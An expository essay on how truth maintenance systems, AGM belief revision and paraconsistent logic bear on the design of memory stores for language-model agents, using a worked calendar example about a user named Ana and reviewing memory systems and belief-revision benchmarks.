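# What truth maintenance systems and belief revision theory offer the design of memory for language-model agents

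## Agent memory and the classical theories of belief change

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model to do tasks for a person, such as answering questions, booking travel or writing code. The model retains no information between sessions, so the agent must keep whatever it needs for later sessions in a memory store, a collection of records outside the model. Most of these records are short pieces of ordinary text. They go out of date, lose the grounds on which the agent wrote them, and come to contradict one another.

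Programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned over stored sentences had the same problems, and researchers in computer science and philosophy developed three bodies of theory in response. Truth maintenance concerns the reasons behind stored beliefs, belief revision concerns what makes a change of belief rational, and paraconsistent logic concerns reasoning from contradictory data. How much of this applies to agents is less clear than the resemblance suggests. The older programs drew their conclusions by explicit rules and could log every step, whereas a language model writes its conclusions as plain text beside the facts they came from, usually without recording how it reached them.

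### Writer, reader and window

Two kinds of model call use the store. The writer runs after a session, or during it in some designs, and adds or changes records. The reader runs in a later session and uses retrieved records to answer or act. Each call works from a window, the records and text that fit into the model's input.

Context windows have grown. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) listed models with windows of 2,000 to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and in 2024 Google reported research tests in which its Gemini 1.5 model handled ten million. Designers still do not load the whole store into every call, because each token adds expense and delay and because models use very long inputs less reliably. Instead, a search step picks a few records. Typically an encoder turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together,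 and the search returns the closest matches. In *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the writer receives the ten most similar records to compare with each new fact. The writer therefore updates the store while seeing only ten of its entries, and the reader answers from a similarly small selection.

Even when a record is in the context window, it may not help the agent. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a store retains from what a given reader gains from it. In its worked example, a plan depends on two yes-or-no facts, but the store has kept only one. An ideal reader could use that fact to cut the expected loss from 3/8 to 1/4. For a reader that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing, the expected loss stays at 3/8. Repairing the agent's behaviour therefore takes more than repairing the store.

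### Six sentences about Ana

Suppose an agent looks after the calendar and travel of a user named Ana. Its store comes to hold some or all of the following:

- A: Ana works at the Lisbon office.
- B: The Lisbon office is closed on 13 June.
- C: Ana is off work on 13 June.
- D: Ana has booked leave for 13 June.
- E: The plan to book Ana's flight for 13 June.
- P: Ana works at the Porto office. (This one arrives later.)

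A, B, D and P are premises, records that the agent accepts from a source or an observation rather than infers from other records. C is inferred. It follows from A and B together, and also from D alone. A justification is a stored record that a belief follows from certain other beliefs, so C could have two. E depends on C.

When P arrives, the agent should retract A, meaning that it stops holding the belief without asserting its opposite. This distinction makes little difference for A, since Ana has in fact left Lisbon. It matters for C, because losing A removes one reason to think that Ana is free on 13 June but gives no reason to think that she will be at her desk.

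### Three designs, and what each does when Ana moves

MemGPT is modeled on the way an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. The model's input holds fixed instructions, a block of key facts called the working context, and a queue of recent messages. The full message history and an archive for texts of any length are stored outside the window. When the input reaches, say, 70% of the window, the system inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. At 100%, it evicts a batch of messages and leaves a summary in their place. The model itself makes every edit to its memory, through function calls. If A is in the working context when P arrives, the model can overwrite it immediately. If A is in the archive, it stays unchanged until a later call happens to fetch it. With this design, Packer and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier conversations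 from 32.1% to 92.5%, but the test measured recall of old facts and did not require the agent to give any up.

Letta, the company that grew out of MemGPT, at first kept the editable blocks. Letta's *Base tools* lists tools to insert, replace or wholly rewrite their text. Its agents now keep memory as text files under git, a version-control system. According to Letta's *MemFS*, files at the top level enter the model's input on every turn, and the agent opens the others when an index points to them. When a fact changes, the agent edits the line and commits the edit, so the old wording stays in the history. Letta's *Context Repositories* adds background processes that review recent conversations, merge duplicates and reorganise the files, and uses git to settle conflicts between processes that write at the same time. But git reports a conflict only when two edits change the same lines, so if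 one process leaves A in one file and another writes P in a second file, git merges the two without reporting a conflict.

Mem0 has changed how it handles outdated facts. In the 2025 design, a first model call extracts candidate facts from the latest exchange. A second compares each candidate with ten similar records and picks one of four operations: add, update, delete, or do nothing. It picks delete when a candidate contradicts a record. In the pseudocode that Chhikara and colleagues published, the deletion branch removes the old record but never stores the new one, so if P contradicted A, both would be lost. This may well be an error in the paper rather than how the software ran.

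In April 2026 the company dropped both updating and deleting. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased important parts of the original fact, and that deletion removed things that later turned out to matter. A single model call now only adds facts, so A and P both stay. The system then marks A as superseded and links it to P, according to Mem0's documentation page *Dream*. An ordinary search still returns both, with A labelled as history, unless the developer asks for current facts only. Since May 2026 the hosted version has also put an end date on an ongoing fact when a new state replaces it, according to Mem0's *The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm Now Has Temporal Reasoning* (2026). Graphiti, another memory system, also time-stamps its facts.

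*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Zettelkasten, a card index of short, cross-referenced notes. Each note holds the original text, a time, keywords, tags, a one-sentence description, an embedding and a list of linked notes. A new note triggers a search for its nearest neighbours. The model then decides which to link and whether to rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags, a step the paper calls memory evolution. The original text doesn't change, so after P arrives, the note for A still reads "Ana works at the Lisbon office", perhaps under a new description that mentions a move. One of the paper's prompts lists "merge" and "prune" as possible actions without defining either. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code has only two actions, strengthening a link and updating a neighbour, and neither retracts anything.

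### Three troubles

If Ana moves to Porto and nobody tells the agent, A is a stale premise, and the agent can't discover this by reorganizing its memory store. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT, gives a similar example. A user who once asked for a dinner tip in Singapore is back home in California and wants take-out, but the assistant suggests places open at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. OpenAI's solution is a background process that rewrites memories as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. This works for records that indicate when they will go out of date, but A doesn't, so the agent needs new information to learn of the move.

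Another problem arises when the news does arrive. Suppose that P comes in, the agent gives up A, and the store never contained D. Neither C nor the flight then has any support. But the writer compares P with records that resemble it, and "Ana is off work on 13 June" shares little with "Ana works at the Porto office" beyond the name. In a store with hundreds of notes about Ana, C could easily miss the top ten results. Even if the search did return C, its text doesn't show that it came from A and B. If the store does contain D, C is still sound, and the writer would be wrong to delete it. The right treatment of C depends on what supports it, which a similarity score does not measure.

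A-Mem's links do not help much here, because they connect notes on the same topic without recording whether one follows from another. Mem0 comes closer, with an optional synthesis step that distils a user's memories into general "pattern memories", each linked to the records behind it. But Mem0 presents these links as a way for people to trace an insight to its evidence, and describes no step that rechecks a pattern when one of its sources is superseded. This matters more as agents record more of their own output. Mem0's older algorithm often ignored an agent's statement that it had booked a flight. According to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, the new algorithm stores such statements with the same weight as what the user said. C and E are therefore more likely to be stored without their reasons.

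Lastly, the store may hold both A and P as current facts. They contradict each other only if Ana works at just one office, an assumption that probably nobody has written down. A reader that receives both has to choose, and Chhikara and colleagues prompted their answering model to prefer the most recent memory. That rule works if Ana has moved but fails if the latest record is mistaken. A reader that receives only A has no sign that anything is wrong.

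Measured performance also lags on contradictions. Mem0 reports an overall score of 92.5 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of recall across long conversations. On BEAM, which goes up to ten million tokens of history, its score for resolving contradictions is 35.7 at one million tokens, the lowest of ten categories, and 32.5 at ten million. The company avoided frontier models in its tests, so a stronger model might do better, but it would still need the search to bring both conflicting records into its context window.

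### Three older questions

*Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) lists the reasons a program with a store of assertions needs to revise them: its sources contradict one another, the world changes, or a source withdraws what it said. No new reasons have emerged with agent memory so far. The three theories address different parts of this problem.

Truth maintenance began with the question of how a program can keep track of its reasons. Shapiro gives the example of a program that has accepted a hundred assertions and finds that the next one produces a contradiction. A crude remedy is to undo the hundredth, then the ninety-ninth, and so on backwards, although the faulty assertion may be the third. In 1977 Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had their program follow recorded dependencies directly to the assertions behind the contradiction. Jon Doyle made this record-keeping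 an independent module in his MIT master's thesis, which *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester 1990) dates to 1978; the journal article followed in 1979. The reasoning program draws conclusions and passes each one to the module with its justification. Because the module keeps track of what the program has computed from what, as Doyle later put it, it can trace the effects of a change through all the conclusions that depend on it. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version attaches to each conclusion the sets of assumptions on which it ultimately depends, which lets a program compare several sets side by side. Either kind of module could help in the case of C and D, but neither determines by itself which of several suspect assertions to drop.

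In a 1985 paper, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any rational change of belief must satisfy, whatever program or person carries it out. Their theory is called AGM, after their initials, and it distinguishes three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, as when the agent learns D. Contraction removes a belief and adds nothing. Revision adds a belief and removes enough of the old ones to keep the whole set consistent, as when the agent accepts P and gives up A.

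Contraction can require more than deleting one sentence. To give up C while A, B and D are all in the store, the agent must also remove D and either A or B, because otherwise C still follows from what remains. AGM's general advice is to lose as little information as possible and to give up less important beliefs first. Its formal postulates specify the conditions a good result must meet, but they offer little guidance on data structures or algorithms. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces this gap through the four decades since. Shapiro found it "most amazing" that the AGM and truth maintenance literatures hardly ever cited each other.

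The logician Nuel Belnap raised a third question in his 1977 paper *How a Computer Should Think*. How should a computer answer questions when its data comes from several sources, each fairly reliable but fallible, and no one has yet resolved the contradictions? In classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, so a store that holds A, P and the rule that Ana has only one office would entail both that the Lisbon office is open on 13 June and that it is closed. Belnap proposed that the computer record, for each sentence, whether it has been told that the sentence is true, told that it is false, told both, or told neither. The computer can then give ordinary answers to questions about other matters despite the contradiction about Ana's office.

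SNeBR, a system that João Martins and Stuart Shapiro published in 1988, did combine the first and third lines of work. It tracked assumptions much as de Kleer's system did, and it reasoned in a variant of relevance logic, a paraconsistent logic that Belnap had helped to develop. When it found a contradiction, it listed the assumptions responsible and left the user to choose which to give up.

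## Whether a language model can revise its beliefs without extra machinery

Machinery from these three theories is worth adding to an agent's memory only if the model can't already work out from the records what follows when one is removed. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by putting all the relevant text into the context window, changing part of it, and asking the model what it now concludes.

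If A supports C, and D could support C without A, then an agent that retracts A should keep C if the store holds D and withdraw C if it doesn't. A model can err by withdrawing records that still have support (over-invalidation) or by keeping records that have lost it (under-invalidation). A test needs cases where the conclusion should stay and cases where it should go, because otherwise a model that always keeps its conclusion, or always drops it, can get full marks.

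### Dropping the conclusion along with the reason

Park, Lim and Choi (2026) used both kinds in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. The model reads some evidence and answers a question. A second message withdraws part of the evidence and repeats the question. The earlier conversation stays in the context window, including the withdrawn statement and the model's first answer.

In the simplest task, SimplePriority, the model sees three candidates with different scores. It must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Say B has priority, so the model answers B. The next message withdraws the statement "B has priority". In half of the 2,000 test examples, B also has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same (an answer-preserving retraction). In the other half, another candidate scores higher, so the answer should change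 (an answer-changing retraction).

The ten models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Before the withdrawal, almost every answer was correct. Afterwards, when the models answered without giving reasons, they were right in 93.1% of the answer-changing cases but only 46.7% of the answer-preserving ones.

A model would produce this pattern if it mistakenly treated B as out of the contest once B lost priority, and picked the better of the other two candidates. It would then be right in every answer-changing case and wrong in every answer-preserving one. OLMo-3-7B came close to this, with 98.9% accuracy in answer-changing cases and 0.2% in answer-preserving ones. The written reasons that Park and colleagues collected in a second run sometimes show the mistake directly. In one example, candidate S loses priority but has the top score of 837. Gemma 3 27B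 correctly stated that the highest score now decides, but then chose X as having "the highest score at 774".

The agent would make the same mistake with Ana if, on learning that she has moved to Porto, it dropped C along with A, although her leave for 13 June still stands. It would then cancel a flight that she wants. It should first have checked whether the remaining records still yield C, as truth maintenance systems do mechanically.

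SimplePriority differs slightly from Ana's situation, because the score applies only once the priority has gone. The task built from ProofWriter, a set of short reasoning problems, is a closer match. In one problem, "Anne is quiet" follows from her being blue and, independently, from her being kind. The facts are arbitrary so that models can't rely on general knowledge. Two further tasks came from the existing benchmarks bAbI, which asks where a person is after a series of movements, and FOLIO, which asks whether a conclusion follows from premises in ordinary English. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy in per cent.

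| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with a brief reason | Should change, with a brief reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The lower rows need careful interpretation. The models initially answered only about half of the ProofWriter questions correctly, so many of their later errors are ordinary reasoning failures, and the 24-point drop is more informative than the resulting 28.6%. On FOLIO, the right answer in every answer-changing case is "Unknown", so a model that answers "Unknown" whenever a premise is withdrawn will do well on those cases. Some models probably did this, since accuracy halved in the answer-preserving cases. In the examples of these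 cases that Park and colleagues print, the withdrawn premise is irrelevant to the conclusion.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, was right in 97.8% of the answer-preserving cases on SimplePriority, but in only 40.8% on FOLIO and 28.2% on ProofWriter.

### Reasons, reminders and training

Asking for a short explanation before the answer (a brief form of chain-of-thought) raised average accuracy on SimplePriority's answer-preserving cases from 46.7% to 74.5%. Accuracy on the answer-changing cases fell slightly, from 93.1% to 91.8%. The gains varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 97.5%, while Mistral-7B's rose only from 5.4% to 9.0%.

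Writing out reasons exposed a different error. In one ProofWriter example, the withdrawal removes all support for the claim that a bald eagle is blue, so the answer should be "Unknown". Qwen3-32B wrote that the claim could no longer be derived, but answered "False". In Ana's case, the same error would turn "nothing now shows that she is off on 13 June" into "she is working on 13 June". An agent that stored the second sentence would add a new false record while removing an old one.

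Reminders to reconsider did little. Park and colleagues tried thirteen wordings on five of the models. One told the model to leave out the withdrawn evidence and keep its previous answer if the rest still supported it, which is about as explicit as a prompt can be without revealing the answer. Instructions of this type improved accuracy in the answer-preserving cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks, while general advice to be careful improved it by 1.4 points. On FOLIO, the targeted instructions made results very slightly worse. For small models answering quickly, as these were, adding a line to the memory writer's prompt does little to solve the problem.

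Training worked much better. Fine-tuning the same five models separately on each task, with 500 or 1,000 examples, raised accuracy in the answer-preserving cases by between 31.5 points (bAbI) and 53.2 points (ProofWriter), and on SimplePriority all five models ended up above 98%. But the models trained on SimplePriority improved by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks, and got 3.6 points worse at changing their answers on FOLIO. They may have learned the patterns of one task more than a general habit of checking what support remains. A designer relying on fine-tuning would probably need training examples that resemble the agent's own records.

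### Keeping what should go

An agent also has to give up plans. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests this in a simulated environment. Each scenario lists some prepared actions, such as filing a purchase order, along with the premises each action needs and any alternative premises that would suffice. Then events arrive, such as a correction to the evidence, a revoked permission or an order to stop. At every step the model has to choose one of eight options for each action, including proceed, verify, withdraw and resume, and a program compares the choices with a fixed policy. The task is easier in one respect than any an agent faces with an ordinary memory store, because the input states all the dependencies and the model doesn't have to infer them.

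Abouzahra ran 350 scenarios with three models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and three prompts, for a total of 3,150 episodes. Withdrawal recall, the share of newly blocked actions that a model withdrew, never exceeded 0.06. With one of the prompts, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 of 372 blocked actions in the main set of scenarios and Llama withdrew none. Qwen2.5-7B often chose to verify or decline instead, while Llama and the smaller Qwen model mostly kept proposing the blocked actions. In Ana's example, an agent that did the same would book the flight even though C had lost all its support.

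Only one episode in 3,150 matched the policy completely. This figure overstates how badly the models did, because a full match required them to get every decision right and correctly report every illegitimate event, such as a forged authorisation. The models were also small and dated, had a long policy to follow, and could write at most 384 tokens per step, so some of the failures may have little to do with belief revision. The recall figure is stronger evidence of a problem with belief revision, because it counts only whether the model withdrew what it should have.

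The scenarios included 34 actions with two independent routes of support, one of which failed. None of the three models wrongly withdrew any of these actions. A model that hardly ever withdraws anything would pass this test automatically, so the result alone does not show that the models handle alternative support well.

After fine-tuning on scenarios that included surviving alternatives, Qwen2.5-3B reached a withdrawal recall of 0.63 to 0.86 and wrongly withdrew none of the 34. A version trained without such examples wrongly withdrew 26 of them. There was only one training run of each kind, so this is suggestive at best. But it fits the results from SimplePriority in suggesting that a model can learn to withdraw beliefs without learning to check for other support first.

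Under-invalidation had already appeared in earlier work. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, a dataset based on a psychology experiment that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. The model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It concludes that she will study late. It then reads a third premise. If this says that she will study late if the library stays open, it suggests a further requirement, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study late. The conclusion should stand if the third premise is instead that she will study late if she has some textbooks to read, since that only adds another reason to study.

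Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and found that those better at revising a conclusion when they should were typically worse at keeping one when they should. GPT-4 Turbo kept its conclusion in 86.7% of the cases where it should have, but revised it in only 16.8% of the cases that called for a change. The best average of the two scores was about 52%, and a model that never revised anything could get 50%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on average.

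I think Belief-R is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest, because its questions ask what "necessarily" follows.

In strict logic, the conclusion about the library still follows after either kind of third premise. A model that keeps it may be applying the logic correctly, while the human annotators who set the answers read an unstated condition into the text. A newer rerun of Belief-R in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) also suggests this. Qwen3.5-4B almost never revised its conclusions and averaged 49.9%, but it scored 94.1% on LogicNMR, a benchmark that states its rules and exceptions explicitly. The model can apparently handle a stated exception, but doesn't supply one that is only implied. Agent memory often leaves such conditions unstated, as with the assumption that Ana has only one office.

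Stating exceptions explicitly doesn't always solve the problem either. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations about invented objects, which give general rules and add exceptions one at a time. A program computes the correct answer after each exception. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" and an update then defeated the conclusion, the model gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of such updates as weakening the conclusion, but got the conclusion right in 20.3%. These figures are for rules that hold by default. When members inherited properties from their class, GPT-5-mini handled updates that confirmed a conclusion about as well as those that defeated it.

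Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 points less accurate on defeating updates than on confirming ones. Extended reasoning reduced the gap to about one point. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not guarantee this improvement.

These studies seem to disagree about which way models err. The form of the new information may partly explain this. Park and colleagues told the model outright to withdraw a statement, which may have led it to drop the attached conclusion too, whereas Belief-R and DERELAB add information whose effect the model has to work out. But the form can't explain everything, because the direction of error varies even within one model and one experimental design. In the tests by Park and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gave the right new answer in every answer-changing case on SimplePriority, but in only 15.4% of them on ProofWriter. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda,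 2026) likewise found, though on a very small sample, that Qwen3-4B never revised correctly when a ProofWriter conclusion lost its support. Making such a model more or less willing to delete records in general would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

### What newer models change

The strongest evidence that models are improving comes from the main experiments by Deveci and colleagues. Their benchmark has 1,440 problems in which rules support claims, counterarguments defeat them, and further arguments can restore them. One of its twelve tasks gives the model an update and asks which claims change status. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34.5% of the benchmark at its best setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 45.0%.

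So the results for small models don't establish a limit on what language models can do. The best current models can probably handle a case as small as Ana's if every record is in context and they have time to reason. This is an inference, since the problems in ArgGYM are mostly symbolic, and Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

Two of their findings still matter for a memory store. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 88.1% on the simplest third of the problems to 76.5% on the most complex third, and a store grows more complex as an agent uses it. When asked to find where a claim's support had failed and what had defeated it, the model got most of each answer right but gave a complete answer only 57.5% of the time. A user might notice and correct such an error in a conversation, but a record wrongly deleted from a store is missing from every later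 session, and one wrongly kept can serve as a reason for new records.

Reasoning also costs money. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the problems but only 61.5% at its lowest reasoning setting, so a designer who wants the higher score has to pay for long reasoning whenever the writer changes the store.

All of these experiments gave the model the relevant material, but a writer that is given only the records most similar to P may never receive C or D. Even a model that revises perfectly cannot revise C without receiving it. To fetch the right records, the system needs some way to determine that C depends on A.

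## Recording what each memory rests on

When a program draws a conclusion, a truth maintenance system records what that conclusion rests on. The simplest kind is the justification-based truth maintenance system, or JTMS, which keeps one current set of beliefs and the reasons for them. A separate program, the problem solver, does all the reasoning about the subject and passes each conclusion and its justification to the JTMS. The JTMS uses the justifications to compute which conclusions still have support.

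Each item has a node in the JTMS. A node can stand for a fact, a rule or a procedure, as Forbus and de Kleer explain in *Building Problem Solvers* (1993), and the JTMS never examines its content. Only the problem solver can therefore infer from "Ana works at the Porto office" that Ana has left Lisbon. This split suits a language-model agent quite well, because the model can interpret the records while ordinary code follows the links between them.

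### Justifications with two lists

In Doyle's original design, a justification consists of two lists of other nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when the system believes every node in the in-list and none in the out-list. The system labels a node IN if it has at least one valid justification, and OUT otherwise.

Mason (1992), in *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, stresses that the labels record what the system currently believes, and that a claim and its negation have separate nodes. OUT therefore means "not currently believed", not "false". If C is OUT, the claim that Ana is working on 13 June still needs its own justification. Qwen3-32B missed this distinction.

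The example about Ana looks like this:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| A: Ana works at the Lisbon office | empty | empty |
| B: The Lisbon office is closed on 13 June | empty | empty |
| D: Ana has booked leave for 13 June | empty | empty |
| C: Ana is off work on 13 June (from A and B) | A, B | empty |
| C: Ana is off work on 13 June (from D) | D | empty |
| E: Book Ana's flight for 13 June | C | empty |

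C needs both A and B, so they share an in-list. D is enough to support C by itself, so it belongs to a separate justification. If A goes OUT, C stays IN as long as D is IN. If the store never held D, C and E both go OUT. The JTMS keeps the failed justification, so if Ana's move falls through and A becomes IN again, C regains its old support without any new reasoning.

A fuller version would also put the rule "people are off work when their office is closed" into the in-list with A and B, because the rule could fail even if both facts are true, for example if Ana's manager asks her to work from home that day. Mason treats rules as nodes in this way.

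### Beliefs that hold unless something else does

The out-list expresses defaults. Suppose the agent should assume a meeting stands unless someone cancels it. The node "the meeting stands" gets a justification with "the meeting is in the calendar" in its in-list and "the meeting has been cancelled" in its out-list. Nothing supports the cancellation at first, so its node is OUT and "the meeting stands" is IN, without any proof that nobody cancelled. If a cancellation message arrives, "the meeting stands" goes OUT. If the message turns out to concern a different meeting, the agent withdraws the cancellation and "the meeting stands" is IN again.

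A needs something like this too. A justification with two empty lists is always valid, so the JTMS would keep A as a belief even after Ana had moved. The designer can instead put the node "Ana has left the Lisbon office" in A's out-list. P and the assumption that Ana works at only one office would then jointly support that node, and the assumption would be explicitly recorded and open to correction.

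Forbus and de Kleer omit out-lists from their basic JTMS. Instead, the problem solver switches assumptions on and off directly, and a default is an assumption that starts switched on. They describe systems with out-lists as "surprisingly hard to use", and some combinations of out-lists have no consistent labelling. For a memory store, switchable assumptions and a few simple out-lists, such as those for cancellations, are probably enough.

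They also warn that truth maintenance is worthwhile only when looking up a stored inference takes less computation than repeating it. They advise against adding it to most programs in Prolog, a language whose inferences take very little computation. A language model's inferences take far more, which makes storing them more attractive, but only if the system can obtain their justifications.

### Finding the reasons in a conversation

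A symbolic problem solver already has the justification for each conclusion, because it applies a rule by matching it to particular nodes. When a language model stores a conclusion without its reasons, the system has to recover the justification from the conversation. In March, the user may have mentioned that the office was closing, having mentioned the office itself a year earlier.

*PACMI* (2026) presents a truth maintenance system for agent memory written in natural language. It takes the dependency edges, which link each belief to the beliefs that rest on it, from the benchmark's annotations and leaves extracting them from raw text to future work.

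StateGraph, a system from November 2026, tries to extract what each memory rests on. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who is free on Friday afternoon. The agent concludes that a review at 3pm is feasible and plans to schedule it. Then the user mentions a flight that afternoon. The flight contradicts the record that the user is free, but not the record that the review is feasible, so a system that only fixes direct contradictions will still schedule the review.

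StateGraph first has a model decide which records the new information contradicts. It then collects pairs of records that might depend on each other, using six kinds of cue:

- both records concern the same person, event or task;
- the agent inferred one from the other in an earlier turn;
- a tool used one as input and produced the other;
- the agent committed to a plan on the basis of a record;
- both records apply to the same limited period;
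- the text contains connecting words such as "because", "since" or "so we can".

These cues only produce candidate pairs. The model next decides which record in each pair would depend on the other, and the system drops pairs whose direction is unclear. For each remaining pair, the model judges whether the possibly dependent record would still hold if the other were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same.

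The edge is STRICT if the second record would fail without the first. It is WEAK if the first record supports the second, but losing it would leave the second either uncertain or still established by other evidence. NONE means the records are related but neither supports the other. A note about Ana's desk and a note about her leave might share a name and a date and still get NONE.

When a premise fails, the system checks for other support before it withdraws anything. That support must be current, apply to the same circumstances, and be sufficient without the failed premise or anything derived from it. A record with such support stays current. Without it, a record at the end of a STRICT edge becomes stale, and one at the end of a WEAK edge becomes uncertain.

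Suppose the store holds A and B but not D when StateGraph tests the edge from A to C. The edge is STRICT. If D arrives later and Ana then moves, the search for other support should find D, and C should stay in the store.

The result is worse if D is already present when the model tests the edges. C still holds if any one of A, B or D is removed, so all three edges are WEAK. If Ana then moves to Porto and later cancels the leave, a JTMS would label both C and E as OUT. Under StateGraph's rules, C becomes only uncertain, and the cascade stops before reaching the flight. A separate check before the agent acts should make it ask about the uncertain premise, but Wang and colleagues report no results for decisions about actions because their surviving records were incomplete. Putting A and B in one justification and D in another would avoid the problem.

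### How well StateGraph recovers the links

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 test cases written by people. In one, the agent has printed a courier label for a parcel to 12 Elm Street, estimated from the label's route that it will arrive on Thursday, and queued an email to tell the recipient. The user then changes the address to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph correctly marked the label, the estimate and the email as stale, and left an unrelated record about a gift note unchanged.

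The main measure, Impact-F1, combines the share of the system's withdrawals that were right with the share of necessary withdrawals that it made. It covers only records that the new information does not contradict directly. Depth is the number of links between the contradicted record and the furthest record that it affects. Over-invalidation is the share of sound records that the system wrongly withdrew. All figures are percentages.

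| Version | Impact-F1, depth 1 | Impact-F1, depth 3 or more | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full StateGraph | 82.7 | 75.1 | 5.2 |
| Without the counterfactual question | 75.6 | 54.0 | 19.0 |
| Without the check for other support | 77.1 | 57.2 | 21.0 |
| Marking every linked record as stale | 74.3 | 49.0 | 25.0 |
| Without following links onward | 71.2 | 17.9 | 7.0 |
| Model alone, with the full history | 64.2 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

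The graph matters most for long chains. When the system didn't follow links, it still scored 71.2 at depth 1, probably because the affected record is often close enough in topic for the model to find without them, but its score collapsed at depth 3 or more. The counterfactual question mainly prevents unnecessary withdrawals. When the system skipped it and accepted every candidate, over-invalidation rose from 5.2% to 19.0%.

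The graph was far from complete because the cues found only 62.5% of the true dependencies, and the later steps only filter those candidates. The final edges had an F1 of 61.7%. Impact-F1 can be higher than this because a missing edge doesn't lower it when the record it leads to should stay current anyway. In a real store, more of the missing edges may lead to records that should not stay current.

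The results call for caution for other reasons too. Each depth had only 10 to 15 cases, and only four of the 50 cases tested alternative support. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and used a single model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off. The model working alone might have done considerably better with it on. The same model also proposed the edges, verified them and judged whether other support survived, so one misunderstanding could pass through every check. The human annotators agreed only moderately about dependency types (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that the correct graph is sometimes debatable.

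### Who should write the edges

A designer can have tools declare the edges that link a memory to what it rests on, have the model write them when it stores a conclusion, or infer them later, as StateGraph does.

Tools are the most reliable source of dependency records for information that passes through them. A booking tool could require the identifier of the record that justifies a booking, and then store the edge from C to E. But a tool that receives only the date "13 June" has no justification to store, and no tool is called when the model concludes C by itself.

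Declared edges can also be too coarse. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried recording only which sources each stored item drew on, such as the calendar or e-mail, and re-deriving the item whenever one of those sources received something new. Every source kept receiving new material, so the system invalidated at least 99.3% of the items that had not changed, in effect refreshing the whole store at regular intervals.

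The model can write more precise edges while the reasons are still in its context window. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered 99.8% of true edges this way when users stated the relations alongside the conclusions, but fewer when the relations and conclusions came in separate sessions. Ana's case would often be the harder one, since an office and a closure date seldom come up together. The model could then cite A only if the search retrieved it.

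*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record within a single conversation. A model classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations: observe, hypothesise, support, undermine, revise, resolve, ask a question, or introduce a new consideration. Ordinary code then updates a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. An observation enters with no dependencies, like a premise, while a hypothesis enters with links to the records it rests on. Before relying on a claim, the system follows its links back and accepts it only if every record along the way still stands.

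Under this rule, adding an alternative reason for a record can make the record more fragile. Each record has one flat set of dependencies, and the "support" operation adds new evidence to that set. If C rests on A and B and the user then mentions D, which supports C independently, the set becomes A, B and D, and C fails if any of the three fails. The map can hold a second record of C that rests on D alone, but then E must be linked to the right copy. A JTMS avoids this problem by allowing one node to have several justifications.

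How accurately the model builds the map depends heavily on the text. On a benchmark of numbered facts, some of which replace earlier ones, the map GPT-4o built from raw text almost exactly matched the one produced from the benchmark's structured updates. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers tracing a fault, GPT-4o correctly identified all the operations in a turn only 52% of the time, even with definitions and a summary of the current map. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 63% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but agents' conversations are more like the engineers' than like a list of numbered facts.

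Finding the affected steps is easy once the dependencies are recorded correctly, which is the difficult part. Given the true dependencies, the code found every affected step in all 64 test scenarios, and so did GPT-4o when He and colleagues gave it only the relevant chain as text.

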